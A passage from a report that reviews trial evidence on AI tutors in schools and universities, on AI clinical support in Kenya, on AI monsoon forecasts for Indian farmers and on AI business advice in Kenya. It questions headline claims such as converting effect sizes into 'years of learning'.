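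The programme therefore probably helped, though the size of its effect is unclear. How much of the gain came from AI is even less clear, because the winners had up to 18 more hours of English than the losers. Spending that extra time with a textbook and a helpful adult might also have raised their scores.

*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and its partner Fab AI, describes a trial in Sierra Leone that avoided this problem by using AI in place of ordinary lessons. The trial covered 48 mathematics classes in 12 government-supported schools. A lottery within each school and grade assigned half the classes to use Google's Gemini chatbot in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks in late 2025. Teachers set the goals and wrote the opening prompts, pupils worked in pairs with the chatbot, and the teacher then led a discussion. Gemini ran in Guided Learning mode, in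 which about three-quarters of its messages contained a guiding question and only 2% gave a direct solution.

The trial involved 1,763 pupils in grades 7 and 8. Classes with Gemini finished 0.258 SD ahead (p = 0.029). If Gemini had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. Without an adjustment for pupils' starting scores, the estimate is 0.216 SD and not statistically significant, but the adjustment is reasonable because the Gemini classes happened to start about 0.17 SD behind.

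Few pupils dropped out. Of the 1,547 who took the first test, 1,423 also took the second. The share was 93.3% in Gemini classes and 90.7% in the others. The researchers told the AEA RCT Registry (2026), a public register of trials, that dropout was unrelated to treatment, although they found a statistically significant difference in their analysis. The difference is too small to matter much, because even if the extra pupils who stayed in the Gemini classes were one SD better than average, they would raise their classes' average by less than 0.03 SD.

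Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained the most. The researchers estimate that a pupil who started 1 SD above average gained about 0.45 SD, while one who started 1 SD below gained about 0.06 SD. All of the benefit came in grade 8. Seventh-graders did slightly worse with Gemini than without it, but this may be due to chance, since there were only 16 seventh-grade classes. In Nigeria, pupils with better marks and richer families also gained more. Both programmes helped on average, but they would probably widen the gap between strong and weak pupils.

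Google was testing its own product, but it registered its analysis plan in advance, and an outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini. The larger worry is that a government might not be able to reproduce the trial's conditions. Each school had a monitor who charged the tablets, fixed technical problems and recorded whether lessons took place, and a national programme would probably have to manage without one.

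### Converting scores into years of learning

Google's report equates the gain in Sierra Leone with "roughly 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning progress". The World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots*, a blog post about the Nigerian trial, similarly claims nearly two years of typical learning in six weeks. Such figures come from a simple division:

years of learning = effect of the programme ÷ typical gain in one year

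For 0.258 SD to equal 1.2 to 1.7 years, the typical gain must be about 0.15 to 0.21 SD a year. The World Bank's figures for Nigeria imply almost the same range. Dividing only Nigeria's English result by the typical yearly gain gives about 1.1 to 1.5 years.

How many months or years of learning an effect is worth depends as much on pupils' normal progress as on how well the programme works. American fifth-graders gain about 0.40 SD in a year, so the same 0.258 SD would be worth about 8 months for them. In a school system where pupils gained only 0.05 SD a year, it would be worth 5 years.

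Converting test gains into learning time can produce absurd results, as the trial in Sierra Leone shows. Scores in the comparison classes rose by only 0.007 SD between the two tests. At that pace, pupils would need about 37 times the length of the trial, or more than six years, to gain 0.258 SD. The figure is so large because ordinary lessons had almost no measurable effect over that period, not because Gemini taught six years of mathematics in two months.

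Researchers also assume different yearly gains for different countries when they convert test-score effects into learning time. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports a study of Goblins, an AI mathematics tutor used in Arizona. Regular users scored 0.11 SD higher than similar pupils, which the organisation that commissioned the study equated with about three months of learning. With the yearly gains used for Nigeria and Sierra Leone, 0.11 SD would equal half to three-quarters of a year.

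Short trials make the comparison even less fair. A trial of six or eight weeks covers a few topics and usually tests them straight away, whereas pupils cover a whole syllabus in a year of school and retain some of it. In Sierra Leone, half of the questions were about material the classes had studied during the trial. The gain may also fade, as most of the gain from mathematics games in Vadodara did within a year. Google's report also states, more clearly, that a gain of 0.258 SD moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th.

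De Simone and colleagues also forecast the effect of a full school year. They estimated that each session attended raised scores by 0.031 SD, so 72 sessions would raise them by about 2.2 SD, more than Bloom reported for one-to-one tutoring. The calculation assumes that the 72nd session would raise scores as much as the 12th, which a 12-session trial can't test.

### Two years with Khanmigo in Tennessee

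A much longer trial found smaller gains. *One Click Away*, by Philip Oreopoulos and Nina Low, reports the Tennessee trial of Khanmigo, which followed pupils from autumn 2024 to spring 2026. A lottery decided which one or two of each school's three grades would use Khan Academy with the AI tutor in their remedial mathematics sessions. Many pupils in the other grades also used software, because 14 of the 18 schools had other mathematics programs in at least some ordinary remedial sessions.

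Pupils in the chosen grades gained an extra 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year on the district's existing standardised test. This is good value at about $15 per pupil per year, but AI may have contributed little to the gain. Oreopoulos and Low compared the gain with earlier estimates of the effect of an hour of Khan Academy practice without AI, and found that practice alone would account for a gain of about the same size.

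Most pupils rarely talked to the tutor. In the second year, 96% tried Khanmigo at least once, but the typical pupil sent it a message on only a third of the days they practised. Pupils who made a mistake in an exercise usually carried on without asking for help. The typical pupil wrote to Khanmigo in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The rest were mostly answers of one or two words, or clicks on suggested prompts.

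Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, emphasised a higher estimate from the trial, a gain of 0.14 SD for pupils who took part actively for a full year. This is a fair figure for pupils who stay in the sessions. The lower estimate also counts pupils who had left the sessions because they had improved enough, and these pupils made up 40% of the sample by spring 2026. But both estimates measure the whole package, including the practice exercises, so neither shows how much the AI tutor added.

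A companion experiment in the same district tested the AI separately. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues gave all pupils the same practice software for one lesson and gave some an AI tutor as well. Walker and colleagues, who count 6,997 pupils in this trial, report that those with the tutor worked more slowly, answered fewer questions and did no better overall on a later test. The tutor helped a little when pupils had to get three answers right in a row before moving on, but only with one of the exercises they had practised.

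Low use is common elsewhere. LA School Report describes a Stanford study of another AI tutoring programme, in which pupils averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, although the schools expected an hour. Half of the 6,000 pupils with access to Goblins solved at least two problems a week, which is unusually high, but only 6% used it for half an hour a week.

Getting pupils to use a tutor more may not be enough to improve their learning. Oreopoulos and Low cite a study in which human tutors encouraged children to use a reading platform, and the children used it, but their reading did not improve. Making help easier to find may not get pupils to use it. In January 2026 Khan Academy changed Khanmigo to open automatically on the exercise page, but the share of sessions in which pupils wrote to it did not detectably change.

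### A university where grades fell

The most alarming result comes from the University of Maryland, which tested its own AI assistant before offering it to all 40,000 students. In autumn 2025 it randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their course websites. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, followed 2,379 students. In courses with instructors from both groups, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in the sections with the assistant. Students' participation in online discussions, quizzes and assignments was also 0.90 standard deviations lower with the assistant.

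The estimated loss in grades is much less certain than the number of students suggests, though a loss this large, if real, would be a reason for universities to remove such chatbots. With all the courses included, the loss was 0.29 SD and significant only at the 10% level. The abstract of the October 2026 working paper, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gives only the larger figure.

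Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, raises a more basic objection, that the measured harm is too large to have come only from using the assistant. Only about 15% of the students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those used it just once. If use alone caused the harm, the average user would have lost about 2.5 SD (0.37 ÷ 0.15), enough to move a middling student almost to the bottom of the class. That is not credible for a tool that many users opened only once.

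The assistant could have affected students who never used it, for instance if instructors left more questions for it to answer. Chance is at least as likely an explanation. The lottery assigned instructors rather than students, so the trial in effect compares 15 instructors with 15 others. A few strict markers or less active course websites in one group could produce a large gap, however many students were enrolled.

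Bartanen also disputes that this was tutoring. By the end of term, only two instructors had the assistant set to guide students towards an answer instead of giving it. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and less than 1% asked for feedback on their own work. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI tutoring does harm. It does provide good evidence that students may ignore a chatbot that isn't built into the course.

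### What students can do without the AI

A student with a chatbot can hand in better work without having learned anything, so researchers need to test students without the chatbot to measure learning. Hamsa Bastani and five colleagues did this with about 1,000 high-school students in Türkiye and reported the results in a 2025 paper, which Walker and colleagues summarise. Students practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. Those with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did better during practice, but in an exam without it they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A version that withheld answers and gave hints based on teachers' guidance largely prevented this loss.

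Other studies in the review found similar losses. Brazilian business students who prepared a presentation with ChatGPT reported spending 3.2 hours on it instead of 5.8, but did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. A much larger study compared mathematics problems that students could easily paste into a chatbot with graph problems that they could not. After ChatGPT appeared, older students spent less time practising the problems they could paste. When they later faced such problems under supervision, their odds of answering correctly fell by about 25% relative to the graph problems. The study was not randomised, but it covered 3.2 million attempts in ordinary use.

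An ordinary chatbot can also help students learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They chose at random which students could use AI. Everyone then took a test without it. Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 0.28 SD higher on this test and 0.21 SD higher a week later, though the second result was significant only at the 10% level.

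Some of the immediate gain may come from cheating. Students in the AI group were more likely to admit breaking the rules of the first test, and excluding those who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules on the second test a week later, so its smaller, less certain result is more trustworthy.

Contractor and Reyes also read the students' conversations with ChatGPT. Of the students who used it, 61% used it only for help such as explaining ideas, 9% only had it do the work, and 27% did both. The students who had it do the work handed in much better essays than students without AI, but they had lost this advantage when they wrote unaided a week later. Students who had used it for explanations kept most of their gain on the test.

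This fits the results from Türkiye, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because nine per cent of the AI users is only six or seven people. They also chose how to use the chatbot, so they may already have been less interested in the subject. Experiments that choose at random which students to steer towards learning are more reliable. Contractor and Reyes found six, and in four of them the steered students scored 0.13 to 0.78 SD higher on later tests than students who had the same AI tool without the steering. In the other two, written advice or a tutor with built-in guidance made no clear difference.

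### AI that assists teachers and tutors

Some developers give the AI to an adult instead of the pupil, or have an adult check what it writes. Google's LearnLM team and the British mathematics platform Eedi tested adult checking in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). Over seven weeks, 165 pupils in five UK secondary schools worked through short exercises. When pupils in the tutoring group made a mistake, the platform connected them at random to a human tutor or to an AI model that needed a human tutor's approval for every message.

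The tutors approved 76% of the AI's messages with little or no change, and a later check found five factual errors in 3,617 messages. Pacing was the tutors' most common reason for changing a message (44% of edits), because the AI tended to keep asking probing questions after the pupil had understood or lost patience. On the first question of the next topic, pupils were right 66.2% of the time after a session with the supervised AI and 60.7% after one with a human tutor alone. The 95% range for the difference is −1.4 to +12.4 percentage points, so the supervised AI may have been no better.

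Matching a qualified tutor would still be impressive, and in that sense the trial supports part of Gates's forecast. But a trained teacher watched each session, so the result does not show how the AI would perform alone. And because the same pupils switched between human and AI sessions, the trial can't show how much a pupil would learn from months with only one or the other.

In a US trial by Rose Wang and four colleagues, 900 human tutors taught about 1,800 school pupils online for two months. Randomly chosen tutors could get suggestions from an AI system called Tutor CoPilot while they taught. Their pupils were about four percentage points more likely to master a lesson's topic, and pupils of the less experienced and lower-rated tutors gained most. This suggests that AI can pass on some of what good tutors know. However, mastering a topic just taught is an easier standard than doing better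 on a general mathematics test.

A broader tool for teachers did worse. In a semester-long trial with 193 teachers in Türkiye and 2,816 of their students, Alp Sungu and colleagues gave some of the teachers a chatbot. It could help with planning, assessment and feedback, but teachers mainly had it write teaching materials, which they used with little revision. These teachers' students lost some motivation and confidence, although nobody had told them about the AI. Average exam scores did not clearly change, but they fell among students of the weaker teachers.

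The two trials may have had different results because the AI gave different kinds of help. Tutor CoPilot suggested a next step to a tutor who was dealing with a pupil's mistake. The Turkish teachers received finished materials, and weak teachers may be the least able to see what is wrong with them. Neither trial tested this explanation.

AI can still be worth using if it saves teachers time without harming lessons. In a trial in England with 259 science teachers, those using ChatGPT spent 25 fewer minutes a week (31%) on preparation, and the researchers detected no fall in the quality of their lesson plans. A school that adopts AI for this purpose can measure the time saved and need not promise higher marks.

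### Why the results differ

| Trial | Length | Role of adults | Test | Effect | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 6 weeks | Teacher kept pupils on task | Written for the trial | 0.23 SD in English | World Bank |
| Sierra Leone | 8 weeks | Teacher planned and led the lesson | Written by an outside firm; half on recent topics | 0.258 SD | Google and Fab AI |
| Tennessee | 2 years | Teacher ran the session; asking the AI was optional | Standardised | 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year | Independent researchers |
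| Maryland | 1 semester | Instructor switched the tool on; use was optional | Course grades | −0.29 to −0.37 SD | The university |
| Middlebury | 35 minutes | Staff only enforced the rules | Short test a week later | 0.21 SD | Academics at the college |
| UK | 7 weeks | Tutor approved every message | Next question on the platform | 5.5 points above human tutors; may be zero | Google and Eedi |

The two trials with the largest gains in school subjects lasted less than ten weeks, so pupils may have been responding to novelty. Teachers in Sierra Leone described children rushing to class. But the records show no sign that the excitement was wearing off, since pupils and Gemini exchanged more messages in the eighth week than in the second. Eight weeks is still much too short to tell whether pupils would stay interested for two years.

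What pupils would otherwise have been doing probably matters more. Classes in Sierra Leone spent about 15 hours with Gemini. Pupils in Tennessee spent a similar amount of time on Khan Academy, an extra half hour a week or roughly 10 to 18 hours a year, but gained about a third as much or less. The Tennessee comparison group had small-group teaching and other learning software, whereas ordinary lessons in Sierra Leone barely raised scores during the trial. Older learning software also produced larger gains in Delhi than in American classrooms.

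Supervision also helps explain the difference. In Sierra Leone, the teacher built the lesson around a conversation with the AI, and 69% of pupils reached the 12 hours that Google had requested. This surprised Google's researchers, because typically only about 5% of people take up a new tool when its use is voluntary. Pupils in Tennessee had a teacher and a fixed time for practice, but they could do all their exercises without asking the AI anything. Students at Maryland did not even have a fixed time for practice.

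Narrow tests probably explain some of the larger gains, as they did for older computer tutors. The Tennessee test covered middle-school mathematics in general, and scores on such a broad test are harder to raise. But the Nigerian trial produced a gain of 0.21 SD on a broad exam that the researchers did not write.

Google's two trials produced encouraging results, while the independent trial in Tennessee produced a modest one. The difference is a reason for caution but does not prove bias, because the trials also differed in their pupils, lessons and comparison groups. The Maryland researchers reported that their own university's product did harm, even though the provost who asked for the study co-wrote it.

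Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 SD, with a 95% range of 0.08 to 0.29. A ministry should not expect that much from a national programme, because the average includes experiments that lasted a few sessions, and reported gains are larger in small, closely managed education trials of every kind than in big ones. The two-year result from Tennessee, 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year, is closer to the usual result of large education trials.

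Companies have since released better models than the ones these trials tested. The Nigerian pupils used GPT-4 and the Maryland students used GPT-4o. A newer model may explain mathematics better, but that would make little difference to a pupil who never asks it a question. A tutor that responds to mistakes without being asked might help such a pupil more. Khan Academy redesigned Khanmigo in 2026 to join in practice without waiting for pupils to ask, but it released the new version to school districts only after the Tennessee trial had ended.

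## AI in health care, farming and small business in poorer countries

AI systems now check the work of clinic staff in Nairobi, forecast the rains for Indian farmers and advise Kenyan shopkeepers. People benefit only if someone acts on the advice and the action turns out well. Researchers have therefore begun to measure patient outcomes, harvests and profits as well as the quality of the advice.

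The results differ between two kinds of AI. Predictive AI classifies things or estimates probabilities, such as whether a chest X-ray shows signs of tuberculosis or how likely the monsoon is to begin next week. Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, produces new text or images. It gets more attention, but many of the documented gains in poorer countries come from predictive AI. Governments there overwhelmingly use the predictive kind, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*.

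### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs a network of private clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and often no senior colleague to consult. Penda added AI Consult, a tool it built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, to the software these officers use to write their notes. An early version gave feedback only when officers asked for it. The current one checks the notes during the visit and shows a red alert if it detects a possibly harmful mistake. This avoids the problem Khanmigo had in Tennessee, where pupils who made mistakes seldom asked for help.

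Penda and OpenAI first studied an AI decision-support tool across 39,849 visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study measured the quality of care, and both organisations had an interest in the result.

A randomised trial then tested whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. It had failed for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the 4,654 patients in the other group.

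Those raw percentages are misleading because the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI patients but 9% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that AI prevented five failures per 1,000 patients. The 95% range runs from 13 prevented to one caused, so the tool may have made no difference.

AI Consult may still be useful. Treatment failed for only about 20 in every 1,000 patients, and the trial was too small to reliably detect a drop of five, even though that would be a large improvement. Detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. The researchers also lost track of 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other, which could affect the comparison because each group had only about a hundred failures.

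The clinicians' records did improve. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and found that with AI, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis being recorded were about 70% higher, as were the odds for an appropriate treatment plan. But the trial found no clear change in the correct use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure and child malnutrition, so some of the improvement may have been in what clinicians wrote down rather than in what they did.

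The tool may still be worth its price. The AI model cost about four US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower in the AI group. However, the researchers had not planned that comparison, and the four-cent figure excludes the cost of supporting software and computers.

Two weeks is also too short to see some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and, with the tool's help, recognised a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. The officer said she would have sent the child home on any other day. A child like that could benefit for decades without affecting a 14-day failure rate, though one case cannot show how often this happens.

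Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool might help more in clinics worse than Penda's, because Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback. That is plausible, but worse clinics are also more likely to lack the electronic records the tool depends on.

### From a correct diagnosis to a healthier patient

AI does much better in simulations. In a study Microsoft published in October 2026, its AI diagnosed simulated cases far more accurately than physicians did.

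AI models have also outscored clinicians on written questions in Rwanda. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda et al., 2026) compared the answers of both groups. The two best models averaged about 4.5 out of 5, and one of them scored 0.83 points higher than local general practitioners. The models remained ahead when they answered in Kinyarwanda, the national language.

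In a simulation, the AI has access to the patient's information and gets a result for every test it orders. Several more steps have to happen before a patient in a clinic benefits, and trials in Africa have measured how often some of those steps happen.

| What has to happen | What researchers observed |
|---|---|
| The AI receives the facts | In Rwanda, nearly a quarter of recorded consultations were inaudible or incomplete |
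| Its advice is sound | Experts rated 92% of 1,000 red alerts at Penda as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate |
| The clinician follows the advice | Penda's clinicians followed 20% of those alerts fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all |
| The patient gets the right test | Of the AI group's patients at risk of diabetes, 5% had a test |
| The patient starts treatment | Of the AI group's patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure, 17% started treatment |

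(The Rwandan figure comes from the World Bank and the others from Agweyu and colleagues.)

The shares of patients who got a diabetes test or started blood-pressure treatment were similarly low without AI, so the tool neither caused these losses nor fixed them. The table doesn't show why so few patients went on to treatment, but a better diagnosis is of little use to someone who cannot afford the medicine or does not come back for it.

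A large improvement in diagnosis can lead to a much smaller improvement in health. Suppose AI raises the share of correct diagnoses from 50% to 80%, so that 300 more patients in every 1,000 get the right one. If clinicians act on half of these diagnoses, a fifth of those patients start treatment, and treatment improves the outcome for a third of those who start it, 10 patients in every 1,000 end up healthier (300 × 0.5 × 0.2 ÷ 3). These shares are all hypothetical, and the last three would be much higher in a good hospital.

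It would be unsafe for clinicians to follow every alert. Experts considered 4% of the Penda alerts unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. In a Nigerian study that the World Bank describes, an AI model did not reliably catch missed diagnoses, and health workers found its feedback helpful but were poor at telling good advice from bad. The model also received only what the health worker had recorded, so it could not correct for questions the worker had not asked.

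Some AI tools serve patients directly. J-PAL's *AI for social good* describes PROMPTS, a text-message helpdesk for pregnant women in Kenya that uses AI to answer questions and refers urgent cases to health professionals. Women who had access to it at randomly chosen clinics reported modest improvements in knowledge, preparation for birth and care of newborns. The World Bank also cites evidence from Mexico that a chatbot offering cognitive behavioural therapy exercises can improve mental health at low cost.

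### Screening for tuberculosis and other uses of predictive AI

Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year although it is curable, partly because many cases go undiagnosed. A chest X-ray can reveal the disease before a patient starts coughing, but somebody has to read the image, and low-income countries have about one radiologist per million people. Predictive AI can read the X-rays instead, and the World Health Organization has recommended it for tuberculosis screening since 2021. A trial in Malawi found that computer-aided screening helped get patients onto treatment. Starting treatment is much closer to a health benefit than getting a correct X-ray reading.

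Whether the software is good value depends on what a clinic already has. The World Bank compares two assessments of screening programmes. In clinics in the Indian state of Maharashtra, the software was more accurate and cheaper than having radiologists read the X-rays. At health camps in Nigeria, adding portable X-ray machines with AI to questions about symptoms found only eight more cases and raised costs significantly, mainly because of the machines and software licences. The Nigerian screening may have been better value than this suggests, since finding people without symptoms also stops them infecting others.

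The World Bank's report gives results for several other predictive systems:

| Use | Country | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Screening people with diabetes for eye disease | Bangladesh | 39.5% more patients screened per day |
| Grading eye images with AI instead of waiting for a human grader | Rwanda | Patients' adherence to referrals up 30.1% |
| Managing medical supplies | Sierra Leone | Access to essential medicines up 19% |
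| Finding poor households from mobile-phone records | Bangladesh | 32% of poor households found, against 52% with a survey of their possessions |

The first three results are improvements in services, but none measures how many people kept their sight or recovered from an illness. The Rwandan study compared an AI result with a delayed human one, so a faster human service might have achieved a similar gain.

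The last row shows that predictive AI can also do worse than the method it replaces. Phone records would have found only 11 percentage points more of the poor households than the 21% found by choosing at random. Poor families used their phones much as other families did, and some had no phone. Using phone records is cheaper because nobody has to visit each home, but it would have missed two-thirds of the people the programme was for.

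### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

In May and June 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent text messages to about 38 million farmers in 13 states with forecasts of when the monsoon would reach their area. A farmer who plants after the first rain can lose the crop if a long dry spell follows, so the forecasters defined the start of the monsoon as the first wet spell not soon followed by a harmful dry one.

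The forecasting team describes its method in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026). A useful forecast has to tell farmers more than they already know, and they know whether the rains have started. Suppose the rains have not reached an area in southern India by 26 June. A forecast based only on average dates gives a 9% chance that they will start in the next week, because in most years they would have started already. If the forecast takes into account that they haven't started, the chance rises to 42%.

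At longer ranges, the AI weather models alone did not reliably beat this simple update. The team therefore combined two AI models, one from Google and one from a European forecasting centre, with the historical record. In tests on 2000 to 2024, the combination reduced a standard measure of error by about 15% for forecasts one week ahead, and by less for forecasts up to four weeks ahead. In 2025 it correctly predicted an unusual pause in the monsoon's advance.

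The best evidence on whether such forecasts help farmers comes from an earlier trial of a statistical, non-AI forecast in the state of Telangana. In *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (2024), Burlig, Jina and colleagues randomly assigned 250 villages to receive the forecast, an offer of insurance or neither. The forecast came about 40 days before the rains and had been accurate to within a week in each of the previous ten years.

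Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they had expected planted 22% less land, while those whose forecast was better than they had expected planted 15 to 21% more, depending on the analysis. Among all farmers who received the forecast, food consumption per person rose by 7%, and an index of welfare that also covered assets and savings rose by 0.06 standard deviations.

Farm profits did not clearly rise. They fell by an estimated $400 among farmers who received bad news, though these farmers put more effort into other businesses and increased their net savings by more than $560, according to a 2025 summary by Burlig and colleagues. Among farmers who received good news, the estimated change in profits was close to zero. Floods that the forecast did not cover destroyed some of the extra crops, and farmers who escaped the floods appear to have done better.

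Promoters of AI forecasts have claimed much larger benefits. *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions* (Graham and Hoyer, 2025), a post on Google's blog, cites University of Chicago research as having found "an almost doubling" of farmers' annual income. The Telangana trial, run by researchers from that university and elsewhere, found no gain close to that size. Even among the farmers who received bad news, about a third of all those in the trial, the extra savings came to little more than 10% of income.

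The World Bank's claim that the forecasts brought more than half the benefit of large irrigation schemes is more defensible. It appears to compare the 0.06 SD gain from the forecasts with a 0.11 SD gain in a separate study of irrigation. Burlig and colleagues caution that the two welfare indices have different components, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

Nobody has yet shown how much the 2025 forecasts raised farmers' incomes. In phone surveys in two states, 31 to 52% of farmers said they had adjusted their planting, according to Asia Insurance Post's *AI-based monsoon forecasting scheme implemented* (2025), though they might have made some of these changes anyway. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*, from a nonprofit that helped with the programme, describes a randomised comparison in the state of Odisha between farmers who got a voice call and a text message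 and farmers who got only the text. This comparison can't show what the forecast itself was worth.

Aitken and colleagues argue that researchers should look at farmers' decisions rather than one season's profits. A cautious farmer may sensibly buy drought-resistant seed that yields less in a normal year, and profits in that year would make the choice look like a mistake. Farmers who understand an accurate forecast and change their plans because of it are, on average, better off by their own standards. This is a good reason not to dismiss the forecasts over the flat profits in Telangana. But the argument doesn't show how large the benefit is, and it depends on farmers understanding a message about probabilities. Still, text messages cost so little that even a small average benefit would probably justify sending them.

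### Chatbot advice on farms

Generative AI could also answer farmers' questions in their own language and at any hour. India has only about one government farm adviser for every 5,000 farmers, and much of the advice is the same for everyone in a district. A chatbot can base its advice on a farmer's answers about soil and crop, or on a photograph of a diseased leaf.

The reported gains from AI farm advice are large. The World Bank writes that farmers using one service, Virtual Agronomist, had yields 1.4 to 1.9 times those of neighbours who did not use it, and profits 2.7 to 4.7 times their own earlier profits. The service covered 200,000 farm plots in seven African countries within a year of its launch. Another programme, in Ethiopia, replaced standard fertiliser recommendations with advice for each plot and reported a 38% rise in wheat yields among more than 50,000 farmers.

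These figures are not credible estimates of the advice's effect. High-yield crop varieties took 45 years to raise yields in the developing world by 44%, and advice alone is unlikely to match that in a season or two. The Bank warns that farmers who sign up for Virtual Agronomist may be more skilled than their neighbours or have better access to fertiliser. Comparing profits before and after also attributes to the service any gains from good weather and higher crop prices. A trial that offered the service by lottery would show how much of the gain the service caused.

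### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues report a trial with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, who ran farms, restaurants, clothing shops, internet cafés and other small businesses. For five months, a randomly chosen half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4 for business advice.

On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenue or profit. But the journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the effect differed between stronger and weaker businesses. Entrepreneurs who had been doing poorly before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the assistant than similar entrepreneurs without it. Those who had been doing well may have done over 15% better with it. The evidence that the effect differed between the two groups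 is stronger than the evidence that the stronger group gained.

Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Weaker entrepreneurs tended to make generic changes that could add costs or reduce profit margins without solving the underlying problem, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. Stronger entrepreneurs chose changes that suited their businesses. One used the assistant to plan backup power for blackouts, and another added gaming accessories to an internet café.

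This result fits Toyama's argument that technology amplifies existing abilities, and it resembles that of the Turkish trial of a chatbot for teachers. AI does not always widen such gaps. Tutor CoPilot helped the less experienced tutors most, but it gave them one suggestion at a time, whereas a shopkeeper with a list of plausible ideas has to judge which one will make money.

### How much evidence there is

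The World Bank reports that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients or care, but the 0.2% includes only studies that tested a tool for frontline health workers with real patients in poorer countries or other places with few resources. In March 2026, researchers searched more than 280,000 papers and, with help from GPT-5, found 9,762 studies of health interventions based on AI. Only 57 of these met the criteria, and 17 of the 57 measured a causal effect on patients' health or on the quantity, quality or cost of care.

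The 0.2% is 17 divided by 9,762. An earlier stage of the search excluded trials in well-equipped hospitals, even if they had measured patients' health carefully, so the share for AI in health care as a whole is almost certainly higher. For a health minister in a poor country, it is more useful to know that there were only 17 relevant studies, and that they covered many different tools and diseases.

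Evidence in education is similarly thin. The Bank finds an average gain of 0.12 standard deviations from AI tutoring, but this figure is based on 17 estimates from only six studies, and the Bank warns that it may be too high.

Funders are already paying to introduce AI in health care without waiting for better evidence. Kudymowa, in *What does AI progress mean for health systems*, mentions a $50 million pilot by the Gates Foundation and OpenAI in African primary care, where the Penda trial found no clear benefit to patients. The World Bank, however, describes the use of language models in frontline health care as "not yet a priority". Some of the new money is going to evaluation. J-PAL's *Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH) initiative* is funding studies of AI tools that help frontline health workers with diagnosis and referral.

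## What the past record implies for claims about AI

Most trials of AI have been short, and few have measured health or income, so forecasts of its benefits must still rely partly on the record of earlier technologies. How far that record should lower a forecast depends on which technologies are chosen for comparison. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes this choice as both an art and a science, and says it is harder for projects that use a new technology.

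### Four possible reference classes

If AI follows the pattern of film, radio and television, schools will try it and then carry on much as before. The blog post *Will AI transform education?* makes this argument on the grounds that people have predicted for at least a century that a new technology would transform education, and have always been wrong. The comparison is reasonable because AI is entering the same institution, and its promoters are again promising every pupil an expert teacher. But AI can answer a pupil's question or notice a mistake, which a film cannot. Some earlier technologies also did help pupils, including Nicaragua's radio lessons and Mexico's television schools. The past record is therefore a strong reason to doubt that AI will transform schools, but a weaker reason to doubt that it can raise test scores.

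Adaptive software is more like an AI tutor, since it responds to what each pupil does. But there are few good trials of it, and *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) warns that a reference class limited to very similar cases may be too small to be informative. The mathematics gains from practice software in Vadodara, the Delhi centres, El Salvador, Indian state schools and Brazil average 0.26 SD, counting Brazil's as zero. Adding Linden's two results from Gujarat, one of them a large loss, cuts the average to 0.14 SD.

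The record of mobile phones supports a more hopeful forecast for AI. Phones reached poor people quickly, and fishermen in Kerala gained within months. Many people can also use AI on a phone they already own. But the fishermen knew their trade and lacked only price information, whereas someone who gets advice from AI has to judge whether it is right and then act on it. It is also easy to pick mostly successful examples, because people remember M-Pesa's success in Kenya better than its failure in South Africa.

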